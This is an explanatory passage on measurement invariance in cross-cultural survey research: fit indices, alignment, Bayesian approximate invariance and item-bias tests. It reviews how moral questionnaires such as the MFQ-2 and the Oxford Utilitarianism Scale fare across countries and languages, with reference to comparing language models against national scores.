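The intercept ν is the expected answer when the latent trait η is zero, and the loading λ is how much the expected answer rises for each unit of the trait. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading or a personal association with one word. A latent trait has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in one group and measure the other groups against that. If a loyalty item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.7, the expected answer is 3 for someone whose concern for loyalty is at the reference group's mean and 3.7 for someone one standard deviation above it.

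Errors average out over a large group, which leaves

observed item mean = intercept + loading × latent mean

A country can therefore have a high mean on an item because its people have more of the trait or because the item has a higher intercept there.

Measurement invariance holds when the group makes no difference to the answers once the trait is known. Writing f for the distribution of answers,

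f(y | η, g) = f(y | η)

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that this doesn't require the groups to have equal scores.

### What a few biased items do to an average

In an invented example, people in countries A and B rate the six items of a loyalty scale from 1 to 5. Every item has a loading of 0.7 and an error variance of 0.5. The latent trait has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both countries, so people in A and B are, on average, equally concerned about loyalty. All the intercepts are 3 in A, but two are higher in B, at 3.6 and 3.3, perhaps because the translator chose milder words.

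The mean composite score is 3 in A, and in B it is

(3.6 + 3.3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 3.15

Whether 0.15 is a large gap depends on the spread of individual scores. The trait contributes 0.7² × 1 = 0.49 to the variance of the composite, and the errors, averaged over six items, contribute 0.5 / 6 = 0.083. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.573, or 0.76, so B appears to be about 0.2 standard deviations more concerned about loyalty than A. With 500 people in each country, this gap would be statistically significant (z = 3.1), and larger samples would make z larger.

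Unequal loadings are harder to deal with. Suppose all the intercepts are 3 in both countries, but two items have a loading of 0.4 in B because people there associate them less with loyalty. The average loading in B is then 0.6 instead of 0.7.

| Person's latent trait | Expected score in A | Expected score in B | Bias in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| +2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | −0.2 |

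The bias depends on the level of the trait. Highly loyal people in B look less loyal than they are, and people with little loyalty look more loyal than they are. If the latent mean is +1 in both countries, B's average is 0.1 too low, and if it is −1 in both, B's average is 0.1 too high. Adding a constant to B's scores cannot correct this. The correlation between the composite score and, say, age will also tend to look weaker in B than it is.

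### The levels of invariance

Researchers test invariance with multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. They fit a series of models to all the groups at once, holding more parameters equal across groups in each successive model.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | No scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Covariances and unstandardised regression slopes |
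| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the latent means |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same, plus the spread of answers among people with equal traits |

A loyalty scale would fail the configural test if its family items and country items formed one factor in A but two separate factors in B. A single loyalty score in B would then have no clear meaning. The example with loadings of 0.4 passes the configural test but fails the metric test. The example with the raised intercepts passes both of these tests but fails the scalar test.

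The general definition of invariance concerns the whole distribution of answers, so it requires strict invariance. Most researchers stop at scalar invariance because, as Leitgöb and colleagues note, comparing means doesn't require equal error variances. But error variances matter for some claims about language models, such as the claim that a model is within one standard deviation of A's mean. That standard deviation measures the observed spread of scores in A, which grows when people answer more erratically.

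A scale can pass the scalar test perfectly and still be biased. Suppose that politeness to the interviewer adds 0.3 to every answer in B. With loadings of 0.7, a latent mean 0.43 higher would have the same effect (0.7 × 0.43 = 0.3), so the model with equal intercepts fits perfectly and the politeness is counted as loyalty. The test can detect a bias that affects some items more than others, but not one that moves all the items in proportion to their loadings, as many method biases roughly do. Researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire to find those.

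### How researchers judge fit

At each level, researchers check whether the added constraints make the model fit the data noticeably worse. The traditional measure is the chi-square statistic, which grows with both the mismatch between the model and the data and the sample size. In a large international survey, a trivial difference between countries in the model's parameters is therefore enough for the chi-square test to reject invariance.

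Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, tested the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire that does not measure moral views, on 56,968 adults in 65 countries. They divided the sample into 72 national groups because six of the countries used more than one language version. Requiring equal loadings across the groups added 284 constraints. Chi-square would have risen by about 284 if the loadings had been exactly equal, but it rose by 2,085. Like most researchers with samples of this size, they relied mainly on fit indices.

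The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model does than a baseline model in which the items are uncorrelated. With df for the degrees of freedom, which are the number of ways in which the data could contradict the model,

CFI = 1 − (χ²(model) − df(model)) / (χ²(baseline) − df(baseline))

A CFI of 1 is a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the mismatch per degree of freedom and per person, so 0 is perfect. For G groups and N people in total,

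RMSEA = √G × √((χ² − df) / (df × N))

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those that the model implies. These are the results for the 72 national groups:

| Model | χ² | df | χ² − df | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,708 | 288 | 1,420 | .983 | .079 | .027 |
| Metric | 3,793 | 572 | 3,221 | .961 | .084 | .091 |
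| Scalar | 12,965 | 856 | 12,109 | .853 | .134 | .133 |

The CFI values imply an excess of about 82,400 for the baseline model. The configural model leaves 1.7 percent of that excess unexplained, the metric model 3.9 percent and the scalar model 14.7 percent.

By convention, a single model fits well if its CFI is at least about .95, its RMSEA at most about .06 and its SRMR at most about .08. The CFI should then fall by no more than .01 from one level to the next. Because there were so many groups, Swami and colleagues allowed a fall of about .02 at the metric step, and accepted a fall of .022 as close enough. At the scalar step they kept the limit of .01, but the CFI fell by .108, more than ten times the limit.

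Many results are borderline. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a scale of support for military AI in nine countries failed the scalar test when the researchers treated it as one factor, with a CFI change of −.015. It just passed, at −.009, when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, which the paper describes as approximate scalar invariance. *Personal Recovery in the General Population*, which compares people with and without a history of mental disorders, accepts scalar invariance at −.011 because the other indices stayed within their limits. Both decisions are defensible, but researchers who want to compare means have some freedom to choose a model or criterion that lets the scale pass.

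### Why fixed cutoffs are unreliable

*The simulation-cum-ROC approach* explains that methodologists usually derive cutoffs for fit indices from simulations. They generate many artificial datasets from a known model, fit correct and incorrect models to them, and look for an index value that separates the correct models from the incorrect ones. The resulting cutoff depends on the model used to generate the data. McNeish and Wolf, in *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models*, point out that the meaning of a fit index changes with the reliability of the factors, the number of items and the number of factors.

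Cutoffs for the change in CFI have the same weakness. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that lacked invariance and found that a limit of .002, a fifth of the usual one, worked well. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* concludes that no single limit is likely to work across a wide range of conditions. It offers software that uses simulation to set a cutoff for each two-group study, based on that study's own model and data.

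The invented loyalty scale shows how misleading the rule can be. With two large samples of equal size, the intercept shifts of 0.6 and 0.3 lower the CFI by about .07 at the scalar step, so the scale clearly fails. If five of the six intercepts in B are instead 0.18 higher, the average again moves by 0.15, but the CFI falls by only about .006 and the scale passes. The drop in CFI depends on how much the shifts differ between items, and here five of the six are the same.

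The usual limit, a fall of .01 in the CFI, is also too loose for ranking groups whose averages are close. If the original two shifts shrink until the CFI falls by exactly .01, the two intercepts are still 0.22 and 0.11 too high, and B's average is 0.06 too high. That error is larger than the 0.04 gap between countries adjacent in the ranking in the earlier 25-country example.

Tailored cutoffs tend to be stricter than the conventional ones, and many published scales would fail them. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* computes tailored cutoffs for 34 published models, none of which was chosen as a test of invariance. The average CFI cutoff was about .97, and only 14 or 18 percent of the models evaluated, depending on the method, met their own cutoffs.

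Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, criticises the common practice of accepting the configural model based on lenient fit indices, then judging every later model only by how much worse it fits. If the configural model has the wrong factors, a small change in fit shows only that the more constrained models are about as wrong as it is. A researcher should therefore check which correlations the configural model gets wrong before constraining any parameters to be equal across groups.

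### Partial invariance

When the scalar test fails, one or two items may be the cause. Statistical programs estimate how much dropping each constraint would lower chi-square, which is called the constraint's modification index. The researcher drops the constraint with the largest index, fits the model again and repeats until the fit is acceptable. The items that keep equal loadings and intercepts, called anchors, determine the latent means. In the example, dropping the equality of the two raised intercepts leaves four anchors, and the estimated latent means of A and B come out equal, as they should.

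A common rule is to use at least two anchors per factor. Leitgöb and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether two are enough. A few studies found that they weren't, but a detailed simulation by Pokropek and colleagues in 2019 found that partial invariance was sufficient under various conditions and as accurate as newer methods. Two anchors give little protection if they are chosen wrongly. If both have raised intercepts in group B, the group's estimated latent mean rises too, and the unbiased items appear biased.

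Partial invariance also corrects only the latent means. B's observed average in the example remains 3.15 because it still includes the two raised items. A study that compares a language model with published national averages therefore can't rely on partial invariance unless it drops the biased items or estimates latent means for both the people and the model.

### The alignment method

Dropping constraints one by one is impractical with many countries. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) point out in *IRT studies of many groups* that 50 countries make 1,225 pairs for every item. Their alignment method replaces this one-by-one search with a single calculation.

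1. Fit the configural model, with the latent mean set to 0 and the latent variance to 1 in every group. This gives each group its own intercepts ν₀ and loadings λ₀. They absorb real differences in the trait, so they can differ even if the items are unbiased.
2. For any candidate latent mean α and variance ψ in a group, recalculate its parameters as λ₁ = λ₀ / √ψ and ν₁ = ν₀ − α λ₀ / √ψ. The model fits the data exactly as well as before, whatever the values of α and ψ.
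3. Add up the remaining differences in loadings and intercepts over all items and all pairs of groups, after passing each difference x through the function f(x) = (x² + ε)^(1/4), where ε is a tiny constant such as 0.0001.
4. Choose the latent means and variances that make this total as small as possible.
5. Test which loadings and intercepts still differ, and report their share of the total.

The function in step 3 is close to the square root of the size of the difference. It penalizes one large difference less than several medium ones, so the method favors solutions in which most parameters agree and a few disagree a lot.

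To illustrate this with the invented scale, suppose that B's true latent mean is 0.5 and that two of its items still have raised intercepts. In step 1, B's intercepts are 3.95 and 3.65 for those two items and 3.35 for the other four, while all of A's are 3. The table shows the results for three values of B's latent mean, leaving out ε.

| Candidate latent mean for B | Remaining intercept differences | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots |
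|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95, 0.65 and four of 0.35 | 1.82 | 4.15 |
| 0.50 (true) | 0.60, 0.30 and four of 0 | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| 0.71 | 0.45, 0.15 and four of −0.15 | 0.32 | 2.61 |

Minimising squared differences would choose 0.71, which spreads the bias over all six items. The square roots choose 0.50, the true value.

Alignment fails when most items share a bias. If four items in B had intercepts 0.3 too high and two were correct, alignment would treat the four as unbiased and overstate B's latent mean by 0.43. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that the method finds the simplest pattern, which may not be the true one.

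As a rough rule, they consider the results trustworthy if no more than 25 percent of the parameters differ between groups. Above that, they recommend a simulation based on the study's own estimates. Their example is a test of civic knowledge that 14 countries gave in two surveys, making 28 groups. After alignment, 33 percent of the thresholds (the counterpart of intercepts when answers are scored right or wrong) and 11 percent of the loadings still differed. The average, 22 percent, is within the limit, and a simulation supported the comparison of means. But the thresholds, which matter most for the means, were well over the limit on their own.

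Leitgöb and colleagues give a stricter figure of 20 percent, but add that the percentage doesn't itself decide whether alignment works, since it can work with half of the parameters unequal if no simpler false pattern exists. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which proposes a rival method for ranking countries, explains why the bias may have to be rarer than it seems. Alignment compares pairs of countries, and the two countries in a pair differ if either is biased. If an item is biased by different amounts in 30 percent of countries, about 51 percent of the pairs differ.

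In these simulations, a ranking counts as reliable if the estimated means correlate at 0.98 or more with the true ones. For 25 means spread evenly over one scale point, a correlation of 0.98 still leaves a typical error of about 0.06 points in each mean. That is good enough to tell the top of the list from the middle, but groups next to each other in the ranking will often be in the wrong order.

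Some studies use a second diagnostic, R², which is the share of the variation in the step 1 parameters that is explained by differences in latent means and variances. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) sets a target of above .90 for R² and treats values below .80 as a sign of poor alignment. R² can mislead when there is little variation to explain. In the life-satisfaction study, one item's loading had an R² of 0 even though it was invariant in 63 of the 72 groups.

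That study also shows how researchers can use alignment without relying on the group means it estimates. The intercepts differed in 35 to 47 percent of the groups, depending on the item, which is far above either limit. Swami and colleagues therefore used alignment only to pick two anchor items for a partial invariance model. They also left out three groups, two because they fitted badly and one because its scores were very unreliable.

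### Bayesian approximate invariance

Alignment is suited to cases with a few large biases. Sometimes nearly every item differs slightly in nearly every country, and a model that requires exact equality fails even though no single difference matters much. Bayesian approximate invariance instead assumes that the differences are probably very small. The researcher states beforehand, in a prior distribution, how large they are likely to be, and the program combines this with the data.

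A typical prior gives the difference between two groups' intercepts a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), so the researcher expects 95 percent of the differences to fall between -0.2 and 0.2. A smaller variance brings the model closer to exact invariance, and a larger one brings it closer to the configural model. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend trying several variances and choosing the smallest that still lets the model fit well. They also warn that a well-fitting model can still change the order of the countries, so researchers should report the ranking under each prior.

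The method works best when the small differences cancel out. It would work poorly on the loyalty scale, where one item has a shift of 0.6. That shift is six prior standard deviations from zero, so the prior pulls it towards the average. The biased item then looks less biased than it is, the unbiased items look slightly biased, and some of the shift ends up in B's latent mean.

### Tests of item bias

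The methods so far judge a whole scale. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, starts from the single item and treats the answers as ordered choices, not as numbers on a continuous scale. For an item with several ordered options, a common model of the probability of choosing option k or higher is

P(answer ≥ k | η) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(η − b(k))])

The difficulty b(k) is the level of the trait at which half the respondents choose option k or higher. The discrimination a is how steeply the probability of choosing option k or higher rises around that level, and it corresponds to a loading. An item rated from 1 to 5 has one discrimination and four difficulties.

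An item has uniform bias if its difficulties differ between groups so that one group is more likely to give high answers at every level of the trait. It has nonuniform bias if its discriminations differ, so that the size or direction of the bias depends on the level of the trait. The levels of invariance also apply to these parameters. In *Item response theory and differential test functioning analysis of the HBSC-Symptom-Checklist*, which covers young people's health complaints in 46 countries, metric invariance requires equal discriminations, and scalar invariance also requires equal difficulties.

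To test one item, a researcher fits the model twice, first with the item's parameters held equal across both groups and then with them free to differ. The anchor items' parameters stay equal in both fits. If the item is unbiased, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution, with five degrees of freedom for a five-option item in two groups.

A simpler version adds the group to the factor model as a cause. It goes by the name MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". With x equal to 0 for people in A and 1 for people in B,

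η = γx + ζ

y(p) = ν(p) + λ(p) η + β(p) x + ε(p)

Here ζ is the variation in the trait within each country, γ is the difference in latent means and β(p) is the bias of item p. In the first loyalty example, γ is 0, and β is 0.6 for one item, 0.3 for another and 0 for the rest. The standard version assumes equal loadings, so a researcher has to add an interaction between the trait and the group to find nonuniform bias.

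All these tests need some items that are known to be unbiased, and the data alone can't show which items those are. Some researchers match people on their total score instead. But in the example, the two raised intercepts add 0.9 points to the totals of people in B. Someone in B with the same total as someone in A therefore tends to have less of the trait, which makes the four unbiased items look biased against B.

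Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Testing the 36 items of the MFQ-2 in every pair of 25 populations would take 10,800 tests, and at the 5 percent level about 540 would be significant even if no item were biased. Researchers can correct for the number of tests. They should also report the size of each bias, because even a negligible bias can be statistically significant in a large sample.

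### Which method suits which data

| Data | Suitable method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three groups | The sequence of levels, then partial invariance or tests of single items | The choice of anchors |
| Ten or more groups, with a few large biases | Alignment | A bias that most items share |
| Many groups, with small differences almost everywhere | Bayesian approximate invariance | Large or systematic differences |
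| At least 30 to 50 groups | Multilevel models, which treat intercepts and loadings as varying randomly between countries | Too few countries to estimate that variation |
| Small samples | A MIMIC model | Unequal loadings |
| Few answer options, or most answers at one end of the scale | Item response theory or a factor model for ordered answers | Options that hardly anyone chooses |

The sample size needed depends on the method and the number of groups. In simulations from *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment*, when some parameters differed across groups, alignment needed 350 people per group with three groups and 250 with fifteen. Atari and colleagues used alignment on the MFQ-2 in 19 populations with about 205 people each, a little below that range. A bias is also easier to miss in samples of this size, so passing a test of comparability is weaker evidence with a small sample than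 with a large one.

Moral questionnaires often produce lopsided answers, since few people disagree with a statement about protecting the weak. The ordinary factor model predicts that answers keep rising with the trait, but on a five-point scale they stop at 5. Models for ordered answers handle this better, but they need more data, and the common estimation methods require the same answer options in every group. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* finds that, for ordered answers with rarely chosen options, suitable fit cutoffs often differ from the conventional .95, .06 and .08.

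### Separating language from country

When a scale fails a comparability test between France and Japan, the translation may be flawed, or people in the two countries may understand an accurate translation differently. Comparing France with Japan can't separate these explanations, because both the language and the country differ. Researchers can hold the country constant by comparing two language versions in the same country.

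Swami and colleagues tested whether the life-satisfaction scale was comparable across languages within each of six countries: Canada (English and French), China (Cantonese, English and Mandarin), Iceland (English and Icelandic), India (Hindi and Tamil), the Philippines (English and Tagalog) and the United Arab Emirates (Arabic and English). Configural invariance held in all six, and they judged metric invariance plausible in four. Scalar invariance held in none, though Canada, China and India came close. So even within one country, researchers could not assume that a difference between two language groups' average scores reflected a difference in life satisfaction. The scale has five items and measures a fairly simple idea, and a moral scale might do better or worse.

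The result doesn't prove that translation was responsible, because different people answered in each language. In the Philippines, the English sample was entirely or almost entirely male, with an average age of 25, while the Tagalog sample was 73 percent women, with an average age of 37. In China, 2 percent of the Cantonese sample were married or in a committed relationship, compared with 86 percent of the Mandarin sample. In Canada and the Emirates, an administrative error also gave the English version five answer options and the other version seven. The researchers rescaled the five-point answers, and in a supplementary analysis they found scalar invariance between the national groups that used five options and those that used seven, so the error is probably not the main cause.

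A better test randomly assigns bilingual people in one country to one of the two language versions. The two groups have the same latent mean, apart from chance, so any difference in an item's average beyond chance comes from the version. This also reveals a bias that shifts every item equally, which the invariance tests miss. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 and 300 people answer each version, the difference between two item means has a standard error of about 0.08. A study of this size would usually detect a shift of 0.25 but not one of 0.1.

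But bilinguals may not read the questions as other people do. Someone who speaks both English and Chinese may carry the English sense of "immoral" over to *bu daode*, which would make the two versions seem more alike than they are for people who speak only one of the languages. Language can also affect the judgment itself, as the footbridge experiments suggest, and random assignment can't separate that effect from a flaw in the translation.

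Researchers can estimate the effect of country by comparing places that use the same language version of a survey, such as France and French-speaking Canada. Local usage may still differ, as it does between Hong Kong and mainland China, so when an item fails a comparability test between such places, researchers need to interview respondents before attributing the failure to culture or wording.

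## What the tests show for the main moral instruments

Psychologists have run these tests on several of the instruments that researchers now give to language models. The results differ widely, even between scales of the same questionnaire, and they rarely justify ranking countries precisely.

### The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The original questionnaire has a 20-item short form with four items for each foundation, two from the relevance part and two from the agreement part. Iurino and Saucier tested the short form on students in 27 countries. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, which examines the Dutch translations, cites their result as evidence against comparing the five scores across populations.

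The researchers divided the countries into three sets of nine, each covering most regions of the world. If the five-factor model failed in the first set, they would revise it using those countries and test the revised model on countries not used in the revision.

The original model failed in all nine countries of the first set. In each one, at least one pair of foundations had an estimated correlation greater than 1, which is impossible. This usually happens when a model has more factors than the answers can support. The nine countries included the United States, India and Kenya, where students answered in English, so bad translation can't be the whole explanation.

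For the revision, Iurino and Saucier pooled the nine countries' answers and looked for five factors as close as possible to the published ones. Only 10 of the 20 items related most strongly to the foundation they were written for. Only one of the five new factors was substantially related to items in both question formats, so the answers seem to have depended partly on whether students were rating relevance or agreement.

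The revised model ran without impossible estimates in six of the nine countries in the second set: China, Morocco, Peru, Spain, Thailand and Ukraine. These are the invariance results for those six:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | .870 | .065 | .065 |
| Metric | .819 | .072 | .131 |
| Scalar | .621 | .100 | .161 |

The CFI was well below .95 before the researchers required any loadings to be equal. When they did, it fell by .051 and .198, far more than the usual limit. In the third set, the revised model ran only in Brazil and Singapore.

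Iurino and Saucier give several reasons to be cautious about their result. They paid their students, whereas most people in the original validation had gone to a website to learn about their morals and may have answered with more care. Every student saw the items in the same order, which can inflate the correlations between neighbouring items. The short form has too few items to separate the effect of the question format from the effect of the foundation, and samples of a few hundred per country may have been too small. But two other questionnaires, on personality and general beliefs about the world, did better with the same students, so weaknesses in the dataset are unlikely to explain the whole result.

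Differences in how researchers collect answers can also make a scale fail. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* found only configural invariance among health professionals in California, urban France and urban China. All the Californians answered online, while some of the French and Chinese respondents answered on paper. The paper lists this difference as a possible cause, along with the wording and differences in pressure to give respectable answers.

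Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) obtained more favourable results for the short form. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a study of 30 societies, they found the five factors in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies.

The verdicts differ partly because this study compared two large blocks of societies rather than 30 separate ones. Bigger groups make impossible estimates less likely, but combining countries hides differences within each block. Suppose an item has loadings of 0.3 and 0.7 in two Western countries, and 0.4 and 0.6 in two non-Western countries. Each pair averages 0.5, so the item looks comparable between the blocks even though its loading is different in all four countries. Atari and colleagues call the two-way split problematic for the related reason that societies differ in degree.

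The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since neither supports comparing means. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the items' loadings differed between the blocks, so their evidence supports only configural invariance.

The full 30-item version has had similar problems. Atari and two colleagues had earlier used it to compare Iran with the United States, and it failed even the configural test. They had found some items hard to translate into Farsi, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural".

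This evidence doesn't support ranking countries by their scores on the original questionnaire, or using those scores to decide which country a model most resembles. Correlations between foundations aren't safe to compare across countries either, because the loadings differ. Researchers can describe answers within one country if they first check that the five factors hold there. Studies in Brazil, New Zealand, Sweden and Turkey found some support for five factors, although the fit was often poor.

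### The MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues designed the MFQ-2 with these failures in mind. They dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the consistency of the scales, and wrote 116 new statements. They then cut the list in four rounds:

| People | Where | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | United States, India | 116 | 90 |
| 971 | United States, India, Iran | 90 | 71 |
| 1,549 | United States, Ecuador, China | 71 | 50 |
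| 3,902 | 19 other nations | 50 | 36 |

Testing items in several countries from the start let the researchers discard those that worked in one place but not in another. In the third round, for instance, they dropped two equality items because the items loaded weakly in at least one country.

The study used back-translation for the Farsi, Spanish and Mandarin versions in the early rounds, and two bilingual researchers also checked the Spanish and Mandarin versions. For the 19 nations, it used the same procedure as for the question about too much money. The 19 nations answered in only six languages, so the study mostly tests whether countries that share a language version can be compared.

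A model with the same six factors in all 19 nations had a CFI of .896, an RMSEA of .052 and an SRMR of .070. Atari and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of configural invariance. The RMSEA and SRMR are within the conventional limits, but the CFI is not. Some items also loaded more strongly on another foundation than on their own. A loyalty item about sports teams loaded 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority, and a purity item about treating the body as a temple loaded 0.21 on purity and 0.37 on authority.

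The study used the alignment method to compare means. Each foundation has six items, which gives 114 intercepts across 19 nations. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Foundation | Unequal intercepts | Share of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

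The loadings did much better. None differed for the first five foundations, and only three did for purity.

Atari and colleagues applied Muthén and Asparouhov's limit of 25 percent to the share of unequal intercepts and concluded that means are comparable for every foundation except purity. One more unequal intercept would have put loyalty over the limit, at 25.4 percent. Equality and loyalty would both exceed the stricter limit of 20 percent that Leitgöb and colleagues mention. Muthén and Asparouhov originally applied their limit to loadings and intercepts together, and by that measure even purity would pass, at 21 percent. But the intercepts matter most for comparing means.

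The result may also be slightly too favorable, because Atari and colleagues used the answers from the 19 nations to drop the last 14 items and then tested the remaining 36 on the same answers. The national samples were also small, so the tests could have missed moderate biases.

The researchers attribute the trouble with purity mostly to Argentina, where all six intercepts were unequal, and Chile, where four were. But those ten are less than a quarter of the 45 unequal intercepts. The other 35 are 34 percent of the 102 intercepts in the remaining 17 nations, so leaving out Argentina and Chile would probably not bring purity under the limit. The temple item had unequal intercepts in ten nations, the most of any item. Some people may read it as a religious statement and others as advice about diet and exercise.

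Argentina and Chile also show that a shared language doesn't guarantee comparable scores. People in Colombia, Mexico and Peru answered in Spanish too, but those countries must have had fewer unequal intercepts on the purity items, because they passed as typical. In Argentina, no purity item worked as it did elsewhere, so there is no common item to support comparing the country's average with others. Atari and colleagues also list Spanish as the survey language in Morocco, although most Moroccans speak Arabic, which matters for anyone using the Moroccan scores.

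Japan had the lowest mean of the 19 nations on every foundation except purity. Japanese respondents may care less about those five foundations, or they may avoid the top of the answer scale, and the alignment method can't distinguish between these explanations.

The alignment results also don't cover the United States, China, India, Iran, Ecuador or Canada, which took part in other stages of the project but not in the 19-nation test. Studies of language models often compare Chinese and American people, and that comparison therefore needs its own test.

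Among the 19 nations, the evidence supports comparing correlations on all six foundations and comparing broad differences in means on care, proportionality and authority. Comparing means on equality and loyalty needs more caution, and on purity only very large gaps are safe to interpret. Egypt's average purity score was 4.19 and Ireland's was 2.51, so bias alone could explain the gap only if it averaged 1.68 points across all six items. But Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Argentina and Japan fall within 0.12 points of one another, which is too close to rank them with confidence.

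Later validations of the MFQ-2 don't necessarily add evidence about whether scores can be compared across countries. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) tested it on trainee teachers in Ghana and found strict invariance between women and men, with the CFI falling only from .967 to .959 over all the steps. That supports comparing women's and men's scores in that group, but it doesn't show whether a Ghanaian average is comparable with a French one.

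### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

The Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of psychology laboratories, had the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale translated for a large study of moral dilemmas. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues used the answers to compare 14 translations with the English original in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*. After they removed anyone who failed an attention check or didn't answer in their native language, their samples ranged from 399 people for Greek to 6,325 for English.

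The translation procedure was thorough. After back-translation, the two groups of translators discussed the differences, two non-academic readers tried the result, and local laboratories suggested adjustments. For Turkish, the network instead reused an earlier version. A bilingual expert then reviewed each translation for Oshiro and colleagues. The experts marked fewer than ten of the 126 items across the 14 translations as problematic.

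The statistical results were much worse. Oshiro and colleagues fitted a model with the two subscales as factors to each language separately. The comparative fit index (CFI) reached .95 only in Greek, Romanian, Russian and Slovak, and was .92 in English and .77 in Hungarian.

The model fitted imperfectly even in English, so the researchers tested whether each translation departed from the model in the same way as the English version did. They randomly shuffled people between the English group and the translated group 1,000 times and refitted the model each time. If the model fitted the real groups significantly worse than the shuffled ones, the translation failed the configural test.

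| Highest level reached against English | Translations |
|---|---|
| None | Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Serbian |
| Configural | Russian |
| Metric | French, Italian, Slovak, Spanish, Turkish |
| Scalar | None |

The Greek answers fit the two-factor model best when tested alone, with a CFI of .98, but failed the configural test against English. This can happen because the English answers depart from the model in ways that the Greek answers apparently don't. Sample size doesn't explain the pattern either. Smaller samples usually make a failure harder to detect, but Greek and Serbian failed with about 400 people each, while French and Turkish passed with about 1,100 each.

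Two of the five metric invariance results depend on a lenient rule. Oshiro and colleagues rejected equal loadings only if chi-square rose significantly and a fit index also worsened by more than its limit. Equal loadings add seven constraints here, so a rise above about 14 is significant. Chi-square rose by 21 for French and 53 for Turkish, but the fit indices stayed within their limits. The rises for Italian, Slovak and Spanish were not significant.

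Researchers can therefore compare how strongly the two subscales relate to variables such as age or religiosity between English speakers and speakers of Italian, Slovak or Spanish, and more tentatively French or Turkish. The tests do not support comparing average scores between English and any of the 14 translations. In the eight translations that failed the configural test, a subscale score may not measure the same thing as it does in English.

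*The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a study of a French adaptation, reports results that closely match the original English ones, but a Turkish validation found that people who scored higher on impartial beneficence also scored higher on psychopathy. This could be a real difference between the populations if the loadings are equal, but if the Turkish translation has unequal loadings, its items may have measured something else.

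### The Moral Vitalism Scale

The moral vitalism scale measures the belief that good and evil are actual forces that can influence people and events. Researchers don't commonly use it to test language models, but it has produced one of the more favourable results for a moral questionnaire. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020) tested the scale on about 3,200 students, with 54 to 200 in each group.

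Three of the scale's original eight items were reverse-worded, such as a statement that nothing is truly good or truly evil. The eight items didn't form the same factors across the groups, so Rudnev and colleagues dropped the three reversed ones. They also allowed for extra similarity within two pairs of the remaining items. The five-item scale had a configural CFI of .992, but this fell to .947 with equal loadings and .810 with equal intercepts, so exact scalar invariance clearly failed.

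Rudnev and colleagues next tried Bayesian approximate invariance, with a prior variance of 0.01 for differences between groups. They judged fit by a posterior predictive p-value, which is near .50 when a model fits well, and they wanted it to be above .05. It was .074 when the loadings were approximately equal, but fell to .001 when the intercepts were approximately equal too. When they raised the prior variance to 0.10 for three of the five intercepts, it rose to .066. They concluded that the groups' latent means are comparable.

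Their best argument for that conclusion is that the choice of model hardly mattered. The means from the badly fitting exact scalar model correlated at .99 with those from the final model. Both models evidently give the same broad pattern, with high scores in Indonesia, the United States, Turkey and Japan and low scores in Germany and Finland.

The order of the groups can differ between the two models even though their estimates correlate at .99. The groups' means have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the two models typically disagree by about 0.2. Israel, France, Russia and Australia are all within 0.15 of one another. The estimates are also uncertain. Eight groups, including the United States and China, differ from Japan by less than two posterior standard deviations.

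Any bias that affects all five items would also affect both models. With the reversed items gone, every statement affirms the power or reality of good and evil, so someone who tends to agree with statements in general will score high, as Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence supports separating groups near the top from groups near the bottom, provided that a habit of agreeing doesn't explain the gap, but it doesn't support ranking groups with similar scores.

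### The World Values Survey's moral items

The 19 items on what is "justifiable" do not form a single scale. Someone can condemn bribery and accept divorce without inconsistency, so an average over all 19 has no obvious meaning. Before testing invariance, researchers have to choose items that plausibly share a latent trait, such as attitudes to sexuality and family life, or attitudes to cheating for personal gain.

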